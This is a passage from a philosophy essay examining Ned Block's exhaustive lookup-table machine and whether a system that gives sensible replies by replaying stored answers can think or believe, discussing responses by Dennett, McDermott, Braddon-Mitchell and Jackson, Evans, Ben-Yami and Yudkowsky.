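The answer defends Block's consistency but makes the third premise less secure. If people would accept that tables think on learning that they were tables themselves, then the table's stupidity isn't obvious from the description of the machine alone. In a note, Block leans the other way, suggesting that "intelligence" has some minimal descriptive content that rules out string-searching, even if that is what goes on in human heads, just as Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant but not a brick. On that view, people who turned out to be tables would have to conclude that they had never been intelligent. That would be hard to accept. It would be harder still to conclude that they had never believed anything, because that conclusion would itself be a belief.

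### Tests without a time limit

The programmers have to know how long the test will last, because any table would eventually run out of replies if the judge could go on indefinitely. Block first responds that people can't converse forever either. Even with twelve hours between question and answer for meals and sleep, few people could keep up a conversation for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred, so a definition that requires unlimited conversation would exclude all humans.

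A better version of the objection appeals to idealisation. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only things like boredom, limited memory and death stop them. Without these limits, a person could perhaps converse for ever, but the table could not. Block concedes this, and in the later chapter he calls it a very important difference, but he says it does not save the definition. To describe the idealised person, one has to separate the mechanisms that process language from memory and motivation, then imagine those mechanisms with unlimited memory and motivation. That requires a theory of how the mind works inside, which behaviourists wanted to avoid.

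This seems right as a defence against behaviourism. But the concession means that a person and a table with the same replies would still behave differently under some conditions, such as when someone changes the machine rather than the question. The adding machines are a small example. If an engineer gives the computing machine more columns, it can add three-digit numbers with the eight lines it already has, whereas any rows she adds to the exhaustive table are blank until someone fills them in.

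Block also imagines tables that never run out. The programmers could keep adding to the strings during the conversation, without seeing what the judge types, and reuse the tape that the machine has already passed. The machine would still be responding to the judge, and Block sees no reason to think it would be any more intelligent. If he is right, even an unlimited capacity for sensible conversation would not be enough for intelligence.

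### 10^1500 strings

The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily" as he says, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, and so the number of strings is

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The figure is very rough. Most sequences of 100 meaningful sentences aren't sensible conversations, which makes it too high, but the judge may type nonsense, which makes it too low. The tree is smaller, since it branches only on the judge's remarks. With 50 turns for the judge and the same 10^15 remarks, it needs about 10^750 replies at the bottom level, which is still hopeless.

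Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and one consistent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. If intelligence were the capacity to pass the test, Block says, an unintelligent test-passer would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physics. He also considers the definition as a law of psychology. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Such a universe would need different laws of physics, but human psychology could stay the same, so the definition would not be a law of psychology either.

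Block is less convincing when he suggests that some variant of the machine might be possible in the actual world. The judge might use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the machine might imitate a rambling, inattentive talker, using a small tree and some of ELIZA's tricks. But even if these measures cut the judge's choices at each turn from 10^15 to a million, 50 turns would still give 10^300 branches. Relying more on tricks would save space, but the machine would no longer be an exhaustive table or have a sensible reply to everything.

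Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, objects that merely possible machines don't count against Turing. Turing called his test a criterion for thinking, and said elsewhere that he was not trying to give a definition. He needed only that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, and the table is too large to exist in the actual world. Copeland also quotes a discussion in which Max Newman remarked that a routine for analysing chess completely was easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. This is a good defence of the test as evidence that a real machine thinks. It doesn't affect Block's conclusion about the nature of intelligence, because passing the test can be excellent evidence of thinking without being what thinking consists in.

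### Dennett's amendment

At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett responded to an earlier version of the paper by proposing to amend the definition so that the table's size would rule it out. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Such an explosion occurs when each further step multiplies the resources a task needs. If each step multiplies them by ten, three steps multiply them by a thousand. The storage that Block's table needs grows in this way. Under Dennett's amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by means that avert such an explosion.

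Block first responds that anyone who makes this amendment has accepted his view, because a condition on how the system produces its replies is a form of psychologism.

He then presents a dilemma about the word "avert". If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may fail the condition, because human thinking may use methods that work only because everyday tasks are short and would explode on long enough ones. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, the table or some variant may meet the condition and count as intelligent.

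The second half of the dilemma is weaker. The table meets the condition only if the resources it needs are available, and Block says in the later chapter that there are too many strings for them all to exist. A defender of the amendment could say that a system is intelligent if it can manage an hour's conversation with resources that the actual universe can supply, a test that people would pass but the full table would not. Block could answer that the same table would then become intelligent in a universe with infinitely divisible matter, even though it worked in the same way. It would be odd for its intelligence to depend on how much storage the universe contains.

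Block also doubts that ruling out combinatorial explosions would rule out every unintelligent machine. Imagine a computer that stores the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they would move, and so what your fingers would type in reply to any message. It keeps solving the same equations, so a decade of conversation might need no more apparatus than an hour. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because it is calculating the paths of particles in order to mimic your thinking. He also describes a robot whose computer uses a theory of your psychology, then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes how your mind works. When someone asks the robot for your favourite philosopher, this person deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding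 the question or the answer.

Block says that this part of his case is incomplete. Far fewer readers are likely to share his verdict on these machines, which do a lot of internal processing and work out replies that nobody stored. They may show that the amendment is inadequate, but his conclusion about the replaying machine does not depend on them.

### From intelligence to belief

Block concludes that the table lacks thought or reason. Concluding that it has no beliefs requires a further premise. Block finds it plausible that intelligence consists in beliefs and desires that change one another in certain ways. If so, the table could lack intelligence because it has no beliefs or desires, or because it has some that don't affect one another as they should. His main argument doesn't rule out that the table believes there are five adults and believes there are seven children, but never concludes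 that there are twelve people.

In a note, Block simply says that his machine has no mental states. One argument for this is that anything with beliefs must be able to think at least a little, and the table cannot think at all. Block seems to require very little for thought. He describes a man of very low intelligence, in the everyday sense, who memorises strings of brilliant philosophy because he wants to appear clever and believes that memorising will do it. Block takes this desire and belief to show that the man has at least minimal thought or reason. If one belief and one desire that together lead to a plan are enough for thought, then a table that cannot think has, at most, beliefs that never combine with a desire to guide what it does. Many philosophers would deny that such states are beliefs.

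The other way is to argue about belief directly. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* points out that, for a functionalist, a system could meet every input-output condition for wanting something and still want nothing, because its inner states lacked the right effects on one another. A functionalist can say the same of belief. Chisholm and Geach's objection allows that someone who says "twelve" may be lying, but a liar has beliefs too, so the objection leaves open whether something that would say all the right things must believe something. If the table believes nothing, then something could say all the right things without believing anything. Showing that the table believes nothing means examining what happens between the judge's remark and the stored reply.

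## What the table lacks inside

Very little happens in Block's machine between the judge's remark and the reply. Block calls what is missing "richness", but he doesn't say exactly what a richer machine would have or why it would matter.

Richness must be more than a large amount of processing. An engineer could encrypt every reply so that the machine needed a billion steps to decode each one before printing it. The extra steps wouldn't persuade anyone who already thought the machine mindless. If the way the table works rules out belief, the reason is probably how its states relate to one another.

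### Monday's replies and Tuesday's

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) imagine a man, Jones, and a twin with a chip in place of a brain. The chip holds a tree of everything that could affect the surface of Jones's body over 150 years and the movement he would make in response to each. The twin would do whatever Jones would do in any situation, but in their view it has no mental life at all. They add that rejecting behaviourism isn't enough, and that anyone who agrees with them must also say what is wrong with the twin.

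They reject one popular answer, that the twin differs from Jones because somebody fixed all its behaviour in advance. They argue that if determinism is true, earlier events fixed all of Jones's behaviour too, and that a few random events in his brain would not make him more rational.

Their own answer concerns the way thoughts cause other thoughts. A belief that the Earth is flat isn't irrational in itself, but it is irrational for someone who has seen and heard what most of us have. So whether a belief is rational depends partly on how it grew out of earlier beliefs and experiences. Similarly, if a brain scientist used a probe to cause the crucial thought of a mathematical proof in someone's head, that person's announcing the proof would not show that they were intelligent. Some beliefs are also partly defined by what they cause. Someone who believes that if it is Sunday the office is closed,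 and then realises that it is Sunday, tends to conclude that the office is closed. A state without this tendency would not be that belief.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call each set of possible inputs, with the outputs stored against them, a *node*. At any moment one node is active, meaning the machine will search it for the next input. Suppose node A is active, the judge types a remark, and the machine prints the stored reply and moves on to node B. What happened at A explains why B is now active, but not B's contents, which have not changed since the machine was built. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe affects what the cook does next, but not what the sauce recipe contains.

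Even with a sundial, the shape that lets it tell the time on Monday is also most of the reason it can tell the time on Tuesday. Its maker has nothing more to do, whereas the maker of the table has to write Tuesday's replies separately. People are more complicated than sundials, because what they say on Tuesday also depends on what they have experienced and thought since Monday, but their later thoughts still develop out of their earlier ones.

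As it stands, this argument seems to prove too much. A woman's belief that 5+7 is 12 can lie unused for years before she needs it on a Tuesday, and nothing she thought on Monday gave it its content. The eight lines of the computing machine's column rule are also in place before anyone types a sum. So the problem with node B can't be that it existed in advance. A better complaint is that the contents of node B never combine with anything, whereas the woman's belief can combine with something she learned on Monday, such as that five adults and seven children are coming to dinner, to produce a new belief that there will be twelve people.

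### McDermott's objection

McDermott replies that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson draw too strong a conclusion. He accepts that earlier states affect later ones differently in the table than in a program that models a person's mind, but he thinks the difference is one of detail and not "in kind".

Part of his case is that a tree shows which state follows which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next. Any program that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, and if it keeps track of a conversation, it will almost certainly never be in exactly the same state twice. A diagram of everything it could do in that hour would therefore also be a tree. Even if the program perfectly modeled a thinking person, its diagram would look like that of Block's machine.

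McDermott estimates that the tree for an hour's conversation has about 10^17,500 nodes. To record which of them is active takes only

log₂(10^17,500) ≈ 58,000 bits,

or about seven kilobytes. Those bits might be an arbitrary serial number. But they might also be organised into sentences saying that the speaker's husband is called Herb, that the friend she is talking to is called Pradeep and that they are discussing the weather, and the machine might work out its next state by reasoning with those sentences. The diagram would be the same in either case.

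This is a good objection to anyone who looks at the tree's branches and concludes that the machine has no mind. But it doesn't settle the question for the machine Block described, which stores a separate entry for every history. For that machine, McDermott relies mainly on the argument that a program could convert a model of a mind into such a table step by step. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson support their intuition by comparing the machine to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott also objects to this comparison, saying that it treats one part of a computer as a person and then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole computer. If the table has a mind, that mind needn't belong to whatever searches the table, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of their brain to another.

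He is right that the comparison proves little, but it doesn't follow that the whole table has what the searching part lacks. It is also hard to judge whether a difference is one of kind without some idea of what the kinds are. In a paper about what speakers know of their own language, Gareth Evans drew a distinction that helps with this.

### One hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Evans considers a language with ten names and ten predicates. The names include one for John and one for Harry, and the predicates include one meaning "is bald" and one meaning "is happy". Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences.

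There are at least two ways to write down what all 100 sentences mean. One is a list of 100 statements, one for each sentence. The other has 21 statements. Ten say whom the names stand for, ten say what the predicates mean, and one says that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whoever the name stands for. Both give the right meaning for every sentence, so no sentence can show which a speaker is using. Evans asked whether there could be any fact about which one she *tacitly* knows, meaning that it guides her although she can't state it.

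Evans thought the list and the shorter theory could be true of different speakers. A speaker who fits the list has 100 separate dispositions, each of which lets her understand one sentence. A speaker who fits the shorter theory has twenty, one for each word, and uses two of them to understand any sentence. Evans meant that a single state in her helps to cause her responses to all ten sentences about John, not only that she responds to them in a regular way. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, contrasts this with the view that speakers implicitly believe the statements of the theory. On Evans's view, the statements describe a speaker's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. A theory that gets all the meanings right can therefore still be false of a speaker, since it must also fit the states that produce her understanding.

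Evans thought that a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, presumably from neurophysiology, would decide the matter. But learning and breakdown also provide evidence. Ten well-chosen sentences are enough to introduce all twenty words. A speaker with a disposition for each word could learn those ten and then understand some of the other ninety without being taught them, whereas a speaker with a separate disposition for each sentence would need to learn each of the ninety. If the first speaker forgot whom a name stood for, she would lose the ten sentences that contain it. If the second speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 866 billion.

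Breakdown can mislead, though, because faults aren't always random. Suppose a tourist's phrase book has all ten sentences about John on one page. If she tears out the page, she loses exactly those ten sentences, even though the book lists each one separately. Correcting a mistake is a better test. If "John" should have been "Jack", she has to correct the phrase book ten times, but a speaker with one state for the name has to learn the correction only once.

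In 1987 Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a condition on common causes. A theory that uses one statement to work out the meanings of several sentences is true of a speaker only if one state in her is a common causal factor in her understanding of those sentences. That state must help explain what each sentence means to her, not merely why she can respond to it at all. The tourist's sheet of paper doesn't meet this condition, because all the sentences on it depend on the paper, but the paper doesn't explain why any of them means what it does.

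### Losing the carry

The same distinction applies to machines that add, and is easiest to see in a mechanical adder with two wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, one for units and one for tens. To add 5 and 7, someone turns the units wheel five steps and then seven more. As the wheel passes from 9 to 0, a pin pushes the tens wheel from 0 to 1. The units wheel stops at 2, so the adder shows 12.

If the pin breaks off, the adder shows 2. It is still right about all the sums below ten. If the first digit is 1, only one second digit takes the sum to ten or more. If it is 2, two digits do, and so on up to 9, so the broken pin spoils

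1 + 2 + 3 + … + 9 = 45

of the 100 answers, and each of the 45 is exactly ten too low. Someone who saw a few of these mistakes could predict the others.

If the exhaustive table loses its entry for 5+7, only that answer is wrong, and the machine still prints 12 for 7+5. The binary computing machine is more like the wheels, in that a fault can affect many answers. If every carry is stuck at 0, it answers 5+7 with 0010 (2) instead of 1100 (12).

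| Machine | Single fault | Wrong answers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive table | Entry for 5+7 lost | 1 of 100 | None |
| Adder with wheels | Pin broken | 45 of 100 | Each answer is ten too low |
| Binary computing machine | Carries stuck at 0 | 49 of 100 | Wrong wherever both numbers have a 1 in the same column |

Someone could deliberately copy the broken adder's 45 mistakes into a table. The two would then give the same answer to every sum, but one new pin would fix the adder, while the table would need 45 corrections. A pattern in the mistakes is therefore good evidence of shared workings only if a single fault produced it.

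### Changing one state

These examples suggest a general test. Set one inner state of a system to a different value, leave alone everything that the state doesn't affect, and then try every input. If *f*(*i*, *s*) is the output for input *i* when the state has value *s*, changing the state to *s*′ affects the inputs for which

*f*(*i*, *s*′) ≠ *f*(*i*, *s*).

A system has *internal dependence* when changing one of its inner states would change its later inner states and many of its outputs. Breaking the pin affects the answers to 45 inputs, while wiping one table entry affects the answer to only one.

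Affecting many answers isn't enough to make a state a belief, since pulling out the plug changes all 100 of the table's answers. The outputs should also change as they would if the belief changed. Someone who came to believe that 5+7 is 13 would set thirteen places or buy thirteen tickets for five adults and seven children, and would probably give 13 as the answer to 7+5, but she wouldn't start saying that 2+2 is 5.

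A table arranged by history does especially badly on this test. For a session of three sums, it stores the answer to 5+7 once for the first question, 100 times for the second and 10,000 times for the third. If an engineer changes one of these entries to 13, the machine gives the new answer in one history and still prints 12 in all the others. To make it behave like someone who believes that 5+7 is 13, she has to change all 10,101 entries. In the conversational table, she would have to change far more.

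A well-built machine may have spare parts, which complicates the test. If the adder has a second pin that takes over when the first breaks, breaking the first changes nothing. The spare pin makes the adder more reliable, but doesn't remove its internal dependence. The test therefore has to let an engineer change a small group of states together, such as the two pins, but not a group as large as the table's 10,101 entries.

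The exhaustive table and the computing machine give the same replies to questions, so the test compares what they would print if someone changed them inside, which is where they differ. This difference is counterfactual, and it exists even if nobody ever opens either machine. Somebody who denies that the table has beliefs because it lacks internal dependence still relies on what would happen in cases that don't occur, but these cases involve different inner states instead of different questions.

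Speaking only of causes, as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson mostly do, may not avoid counterfactuals. The pin moved the tens wheel this morning, and although that sounds like a fact about this morning alone, it is natural to explain what the pin did by saying that the wheel wouldn't have moved without it. And when Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say what a belief *tends* to cause, they are plainly talking about more than what it has caused so far.

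### A record of the judge's words

The table does have some internal dependence. The machine has an inner state, the currently active node, and changing it changes almost everything the machine prints afterward.

Suppose the judge types that five adults and seven children are coming to dinner. The machine keeps a record of his remarks so that it can find the matching entry next time. An engineer now changes "seven" to "eight" in the record. If the judge asks how many people are coming, the machine prints "thirteen". It also recommends thirteen chairs and reports three more children than adults. This one change affects the outputs just as if a person had changed her mind about the number of children. McDermott says that one can give a precise meaning to the statement that such a program remembers being asked to solve three arithmetic problems. He seems to be right in cases like this, because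 the record does much of what a memory does.

However, the record contains only what the judge has typed. When a person works out that twelve people are coming, she forms a new belief, which she can use to count chairs and buy desserts. If she miscalculates and gets thirteen, she puts out thirteen chairs and buys thirteen desserts, although she still believes that five adults and seven children are coming. The table has no state that stores the total before it gives a reply about chairs or desserts. It goes from the judge's words to each reply through a different entry, so an engineer can't change the conclusion while leaving the premises as they were.

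The record also contains nothing that the aunt is supposed to have known before the conversation began. If her husband is called Herb, the name is in a vast number of replies, and changing it in one doesn't change it in the others. A person normally has something that makes all her answers about her husband agree, and that she could also use to address a letter or recognise his coat, but nothing in the table does this.

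The table has a state that carries what the judge has told it, but it has no states for conclusions that it can reuse, and no single state for anything it is supposed to have known all along. This objection is more definite than saying that the table lacks richness, and it gives a sense in which the table is different in kind. McDermott could still reply that two mechanisms can differ in kind and both have beliefs. An answer to him would have to show that believers need the kinds of state the table lacks.

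### Believers with little structure

The independence of the table's answers to different sums does not alone show that it believes nothing. Not all beliefs depend on each other as the adder's answers do. A child who has memorized her multiplication table can forget 7×8 and still know 6×8. Evans's speaker with 100 separate dispositions knows what each of her sentences means, even though she learned them one at a time, like a tourist learning phrases. Both are people with minds, and Evans never meant his distinction to separate believers from everything else.

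The child has a state with many uses. She can use 7×8 to count the eggs in seven boxes of eight, to check a bill or to correct her brother. Evans treated this range of uses as a mark of belief. A man who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid eating it, keep it away from his children or use it to kill an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants. A rat that has learned to avoid the same substance may have a state that only keeps it from eating the substance. Because tacit knowledge of a language is used only to understand and produce sentences, Evans denied that it is belief.

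This suggests a weaker requirement, that a belief must be a state, or a small group of states, that would affect many different activities if it changed. The child's knowledge of 7×8 meets this requirement. The entry for 5+7 in the simple addition table doesn't, because the machine uses it for only one thing. Block's larger table controls a robot that does many things, but nothing the table is supposed to have known beforehand corresponds to a single state that would affect them all if it changed.

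The weaker requirement also avoids a problem in Block's account. In a note about other machines, he suggests that some systems that manipulate symbols aren't intelligent because the causal relations among their states "do not mirror" those among our mental states. Taken strictly, this condition would exclude his Martians, whom he wants to count as intelligent. A Martian could meet the weaker requirement without sharing any particular mechanism with us.

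This requirement may still be too strong for simple believers. If McCarthy is right that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, that belief has just one use, so someone who agrees with him can't use the requirement against the table. Pelczar thinks a being with a table for a brain would share the beliefs of the person it imitates, so he would presumably say the requirement only describes how human beliefs happen to work.

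### Tables that share entries

Someone might be able to give a table the missing structure just by changing which questions lead to which entries. The addition table has 100 entries, but 5+7 and 7+5 could share one, as could every other such pair, which would leave 55. If all sums with the same answer share an entry, only 19 are left, for the answers from 0 to 18. Changing the 12 to 13 then changes the answers to seven sums, including 6+6 and 3+9.

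The machine has gained some internal dependence, but it is no closer to having a mind. In a conversational table wired in the same way, every reply of "Yes" would come from one entry. If an engineer changed that entry to "No", the machine would reverse its answers to an enormous number of otherwise unrelated questions, which no change of belief would do.

Other kinds of sharing do better. McDermott describes a judge who types "My name is Pradeep" and says that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a programmer could replace them all with one branch and a storage location for the name. If someone changed the stored name from Pradeep to Michio, all later replies that used it would change, just as a person's would if they misremembered the name. But ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist, does something similar. In Block's account, it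 can store a remark such as "My boyfriend made me come here" and bring it up again when it has no better reply, yet few people think that it has a belief about the boyfriend. So a machine can have a state that influences a few replies in the right way and still, by most people's standards, have no beliefs.

McDermott doesn't allow such devices in an exhaustive table. He remarks that "one man's tricks are another man's trade", since enough of them would turn the table into an ordinary program. There is no obvious point at which this happens. But a machine would no longer need a stored reply for every history if it had one state for the husband's name, another for the number of guests and others for its conclusions, and used them on any topic where they mattered. Such a machine might still lack beliefs, but the reason couldn't be that it only replayed stored answers.

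The hardest problem for the test is saying what counts as a single state. In a brain, a belief may be spread over millions of connections, each of which also helps to store other beliefs. Changing one connection would not amount to changing a belief, so an engineer would have to change a whole pattern of them. Researchers who intervene on the inner states of language models also have to find such patterns first. A defender of the table can then argue that the 10,101 entries for 5+7 are a pattern too, and that together they are the machine's belief that 5+7 is 12.

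The best reply is that scattered parts make up one state only if something in the system keeps them consistent. When a person learns that she was wrong about a sum, that one experience changes however many connections in her brain need to change. Nothing in the table connects its 10,101 entries with one another. Their common cause, whoever or whatever filled them in, is outside the machine.

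## Where the recorded answers came from

The answers in a table agree with one another because whatever filled it in made them agree. In Block's story, a team of people filled it in, but a computer program could have done so too, as could chance, in principle. Tables with these three origins might have identical entries. Anyone who thinks that one of them believes something and another doesn't must therefore hold that a machine's past can affect what it believes now.

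### Answers that people wrote

Block imagines the machine making a good pun and its programmers saying that their clever colleague Jones thought of it. Block objects that defining intelligence as a capacity to reply can't separate a machine's own intelligence from that of the people who programmed it.

Anyone who builds an intelligent machine will presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and Block says the intelligence it then shows will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did most to produce it. So he isn't making the general complaint that machines can do only what their makers put into them. McDermott adds that a program can play a game much better than its programmer. If it comes to believe that it can force a win, the programmer may never have seen far enough ahead to have that belief. Similarly, the engineer who builds the computing machine's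 column rule need not think about 5+7 at all, whereas whoever fills in the exhaustive table has to decide that the answer is 12.

However, even if the programmers deserve credit for all the intelligence in the machine's answers, they need not hold the beliefs those answers express. When they have the aunt say that her husband is called Herb, none of them believes that he or she has a husband called Herb. They believe only that the aunt would say so.

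### A radio with a delay

Block said his machine was unlike a two-way radio because the people who wrote the table never hear the judge. McDermott argues that this makes no difference.

McDermott starts with an actor who reads each of the judge's remarks and answers as the aunt would. Anyone who entered this actor in Turing's test as a machine would be cheating. McDermott then replaces the actor with 10^367 tiny ones, his rough estimate of how many remarks a judge could type in one turn. Before the judge types anything, each actor records a reply to a different remark. When the judge's remark arrives, the machine plays the matching recording, and the actors start preparing for the next turn. The judge is still talking to actors, and the recording is "just a transmission line with a delay". With 10^734 actors, the troupe can stay two turns ahead, and with enough of them it can record the whole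 hour in advance. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he rules that a table made this way can't take the test. Richard Purtill had made a similar point in 1971. He said that if a programmer wrote the answers beforehand, the judge only has to tell which of two sets of human answers came through a computer.

As the actors record further ahead, though, the judge's actual words can influence fewer of their replies. Suppose the conversation has 50 turns and the actors stay *k* turns ahead. They record the first *k* replies before hearing anything from the judge, but when they compose a later reply, they know how the conversation began. The judge's words can therefore influence 50 − *k* of the replies. That is all 50 if the actors answer live, 49 if they stay one turn ahead, and none if they record everything in advance. Block draws this distinction between his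 machine and the radio, and it can be real even though no single step looks decisive.

McDermott's rule also protects the test, but not the definition that Block attacks. Organisers can exclude a table made by actors, but the definition counts anything with the capacity for sensible conversation as intelligent, however it was made. In an online comment, NedBlock (2010), apparently the philosopher himself, insists that the whole idea is to use "live intelligent humans" to store the replies. If McDermott is right that such a table merely passes on the actors' thoughts, this supports Block's view that the table has no thoughts of its own.

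### Whispered lines

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that, as far as psychology is concerned, the inner processes may be chaotic. He compares the machine's replies to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers lines for another to speak. The speaker may sound eloquent, but a bystander who overhears the whispering can tell that he is repeating someone else's words without knowing anything about the speaker's brain.

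The comparison to whispered answers fits a table that people wrote. It suggests that whether someone is speaking for themselves or repeating can depend on their relation to other people. It is harder to apply to a table that a program or chance produced, because no person supplied the answers. Extending Ben-Yami's argument to those tables would require finding another flaw in their behaviour.

One possible flaw is that the machine can't tell the time. In an earlier paper, *A note on the Chinese room* (1993), Ben-Yami discusses John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Ben-Yami objects that the man couldn't correctly answer "What is the time?", as a real Chinese speaker can, and that every way he considers of enabling the room to do so would also give it understanding. Block's typing machine has the same weakness, since a stored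 reply of "ten past three" is right only if the session starts at the expected moment. But a person without a watch or a window can't tell the time either, and Block's robot could look at a clock, because its table covers every series of pictures its eyes can deliver. Anyone who relied on this flaw would have to accept that the robot understands or look inside it for the reason it doesn't.

### Turning a program into a table

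Someone could also make a table without anybody inventing the replies, for instance by predicting them from a psychological theory, as Block suggested for the aunt. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) points out that a robot with such a table might even answer suitably in a false-belief task, which tests whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken.

McDermott's main argument starts from a program that models a person. He assumes the program might have the person's beliefs and desires, and he leaves consciousness aside. He doesn't claim to know this is possible, but he thinks we can't rule it out, partly because much of cognitive science uses it as a working assumption. Someone who is sure no program could believe anything will reject the assumption, but doesn't need Block's table to show that passing the test isn't enough.

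The program runs in a loop. It reads a remark, reacts to it using its *knowledge base*, which is a store of what the aunt believes, updates the store and reads the next remark. McDermott turns this program into a table by steps that leave its replies unchanged. Somewhat simplified, they are:

1. Write out the loop as a series of separate passes, as many as fit into an hour. Programmers call this *unrolling* a loop and sometimes do it to make a program faster.
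2. Wherever the program reads a remark, add a branch for each remark that the judge could type, with a copy of the instructions for reacting to it.
3. In each branch, the remark and the contents of the knowledge base are now fixed. Work out the reaction in advance, including any random choices, and replace the instructions with the reply.
4. Repeat this for every later remark until the hour runs out, then rearrange the branches into one list that pairs each series of remarks with a reply.

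The result is Block's table. McDermott asks at what point the intelligent program stopped being intelligent. He compares the steps to the changes routinely made by *optimising compilers*, which rewrite programs to make them run more efficiently. None of the steps changes what the program would say. He says that if the aunt likes to talk about Tolkien, then so does the program that models her, and so does the table.

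An engineer can do the same to the computing machine by making it add each of the 100 pairs of digits and storing the results. The next table shows the machine before, during and after the change.

| Version | What it does with 5 and 7 | Single fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adding procedure for all pairs | Adds them | Carries stuck at 0 | 49 of 100 |
| A separate copy of the procedure for each pair | Adds them | Carries stuck at 0 in the copy for 5+7 | 1 of 100 |
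| A stored result for each pair | Looks up 12 | Entry for 5+7 lost | 1 of 100 |

All three versions give the same hundred answers. The version with separate copies still adds, but its sums no longer depend on a shared mechanism, so one fault no longer spoils many of them. The version with stored results has neither the shared mechanism nor the adding. People who disagree about what a believer needs may therefore answer McDermott's question differently.

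The same happens to the aunt's beliefs. McDermott explains that the program at first stores her husband's name once, in the knowledge base. As the branches multiply, the reply "Herb" appears in a huge number of them, until the program no longer needs a knowledge base. He jokes that this is "behaviorist heaven", where any fact about what the program believes amounts to an extremely long list of dispositions to reply.

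### What the small steps preserve

The engineer could also replace the calculations with stored results one pair at a time. Each time she stores the answer to one of the 49 pairs that need a carry, a stuck carry would spoil one fewer answer. The machine prints the same answers throughout, but the share that this fault would spoil falls gradually from nearly half to none. If having beliefs requires some degree of internal dependence, beliefs could fade in the same way, without vanishing at any particular step.

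Someone convinced that a table believes nothing could also run McDermott's steps in reverse, from the table back to the program, and conclude that the program believes nothing either. To rule this out, McDermott needs to show that his steps preserve everything that matters to having a mind, but he proves only that they preserve the reply to every series of remarks. That is enough for a strict behaviourist or one of Pelczar's input-output functionalists. Anyone who thinks belief also depends on how inner states affect one another can accept the proof but reject the conclusion.

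McDermott anticipates the complaint that his steps replace thinking with mere dispositions. He replies that behaviourism failed because nobody could list the behaviour that goes with a belief without mentioning other mental states. Only finitely many things can happen in an hour of typed conversation, so here the list could be finished. But even if someone listed everything the aunt would say if she believed that her husband was called Herb, her belief need not consist in being disposed to say those things. Similarly, someone could list all 45 wrong answers that an adder gives when its pin is broken, but those answers are only effects of the break.

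### When the thinking took place

Before anyone can store 12 as the answer to 5+7, someone or something usually has to add 5 and 7. Likewise, once the judge's remark and the aunt's beliefs are fixed, working out her reaction in advance looks much like running the program on that remark. If the program thinks when it runs, the thinking seems to happen while the compiler makes the table, once for every possible conversation. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) extends this reasoning to consciousness, concluding that computing such a table from a description of a human brain would create a vast number of people, some of them in extreme pain.

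McDermott rules out tables made by sentient beings acting out every possible conversation. He thinks his own method avoids this problem because its steps are mindless, even though the program they start from has mental states. But if making the table involves running the program, then the program has also acted out every conversation, and the table passes on its thoughts after a delay. McDermott could reply that a sophisticated compiler might find the right replies without going through the aunt's reasoning, but then it would be less clear why the table should inherit her beliefs.

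A person can believe an answer she reached earlier. A woman preparing for a job interview may work out at home why she wants the job, then give her answer the next day without thinking it through again, and still believe it. But she has kept her conclusion in a form she can use for other things, such as deciding whether to accept a lower salary. The table keeps only the replies, because the knowledge base that could have been used this way is gone.

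Yudkowsky mainly asks how a table could come to talk like a person, since it would be an enormous coincidence if nothing explained it. He compares a table computed from a description of a brain to a mobile phone, which can utter speeches about consciousness because a conscious person is talking at the other end. If someone picked the right table out of a bin containing every possible table, he says, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. He is arguing against the idea of a *zombie*, a being that philosophers imagine as behaving just like a person without being conscious.

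Tracing a table's apparent beliefs to a source can't show that the table has no beliefs. A child's answer to 5+7 may come from her teacher, who got it from an earlier teacher, yet the child believes it too. So the comparison between a table and a phone must rely on something the child has and the phone lacks. McDermott thinks a table computed from a program with a mind inherits the program's mental states, while Yudkowsky thinks a table computed from a conscious brain only transmits what the brain would have said. They disagree about tables with the same origin, so knowing how a table came about can't settle which of them is right.

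### Answers that arrived by chance

If someone fills in the 100 entries of an addition table with random numbers from 0 to 18, the chance that all of them are right is 1 in 19^100, or about 1 in 10^128. Suppose it happens anyway. The table needed luck only once, when it was filled in, whereas the fixed recording needs luck every time somebody chooses three sums. Since then, the table has been disposed to print 12 whenever anyone types 5+7.

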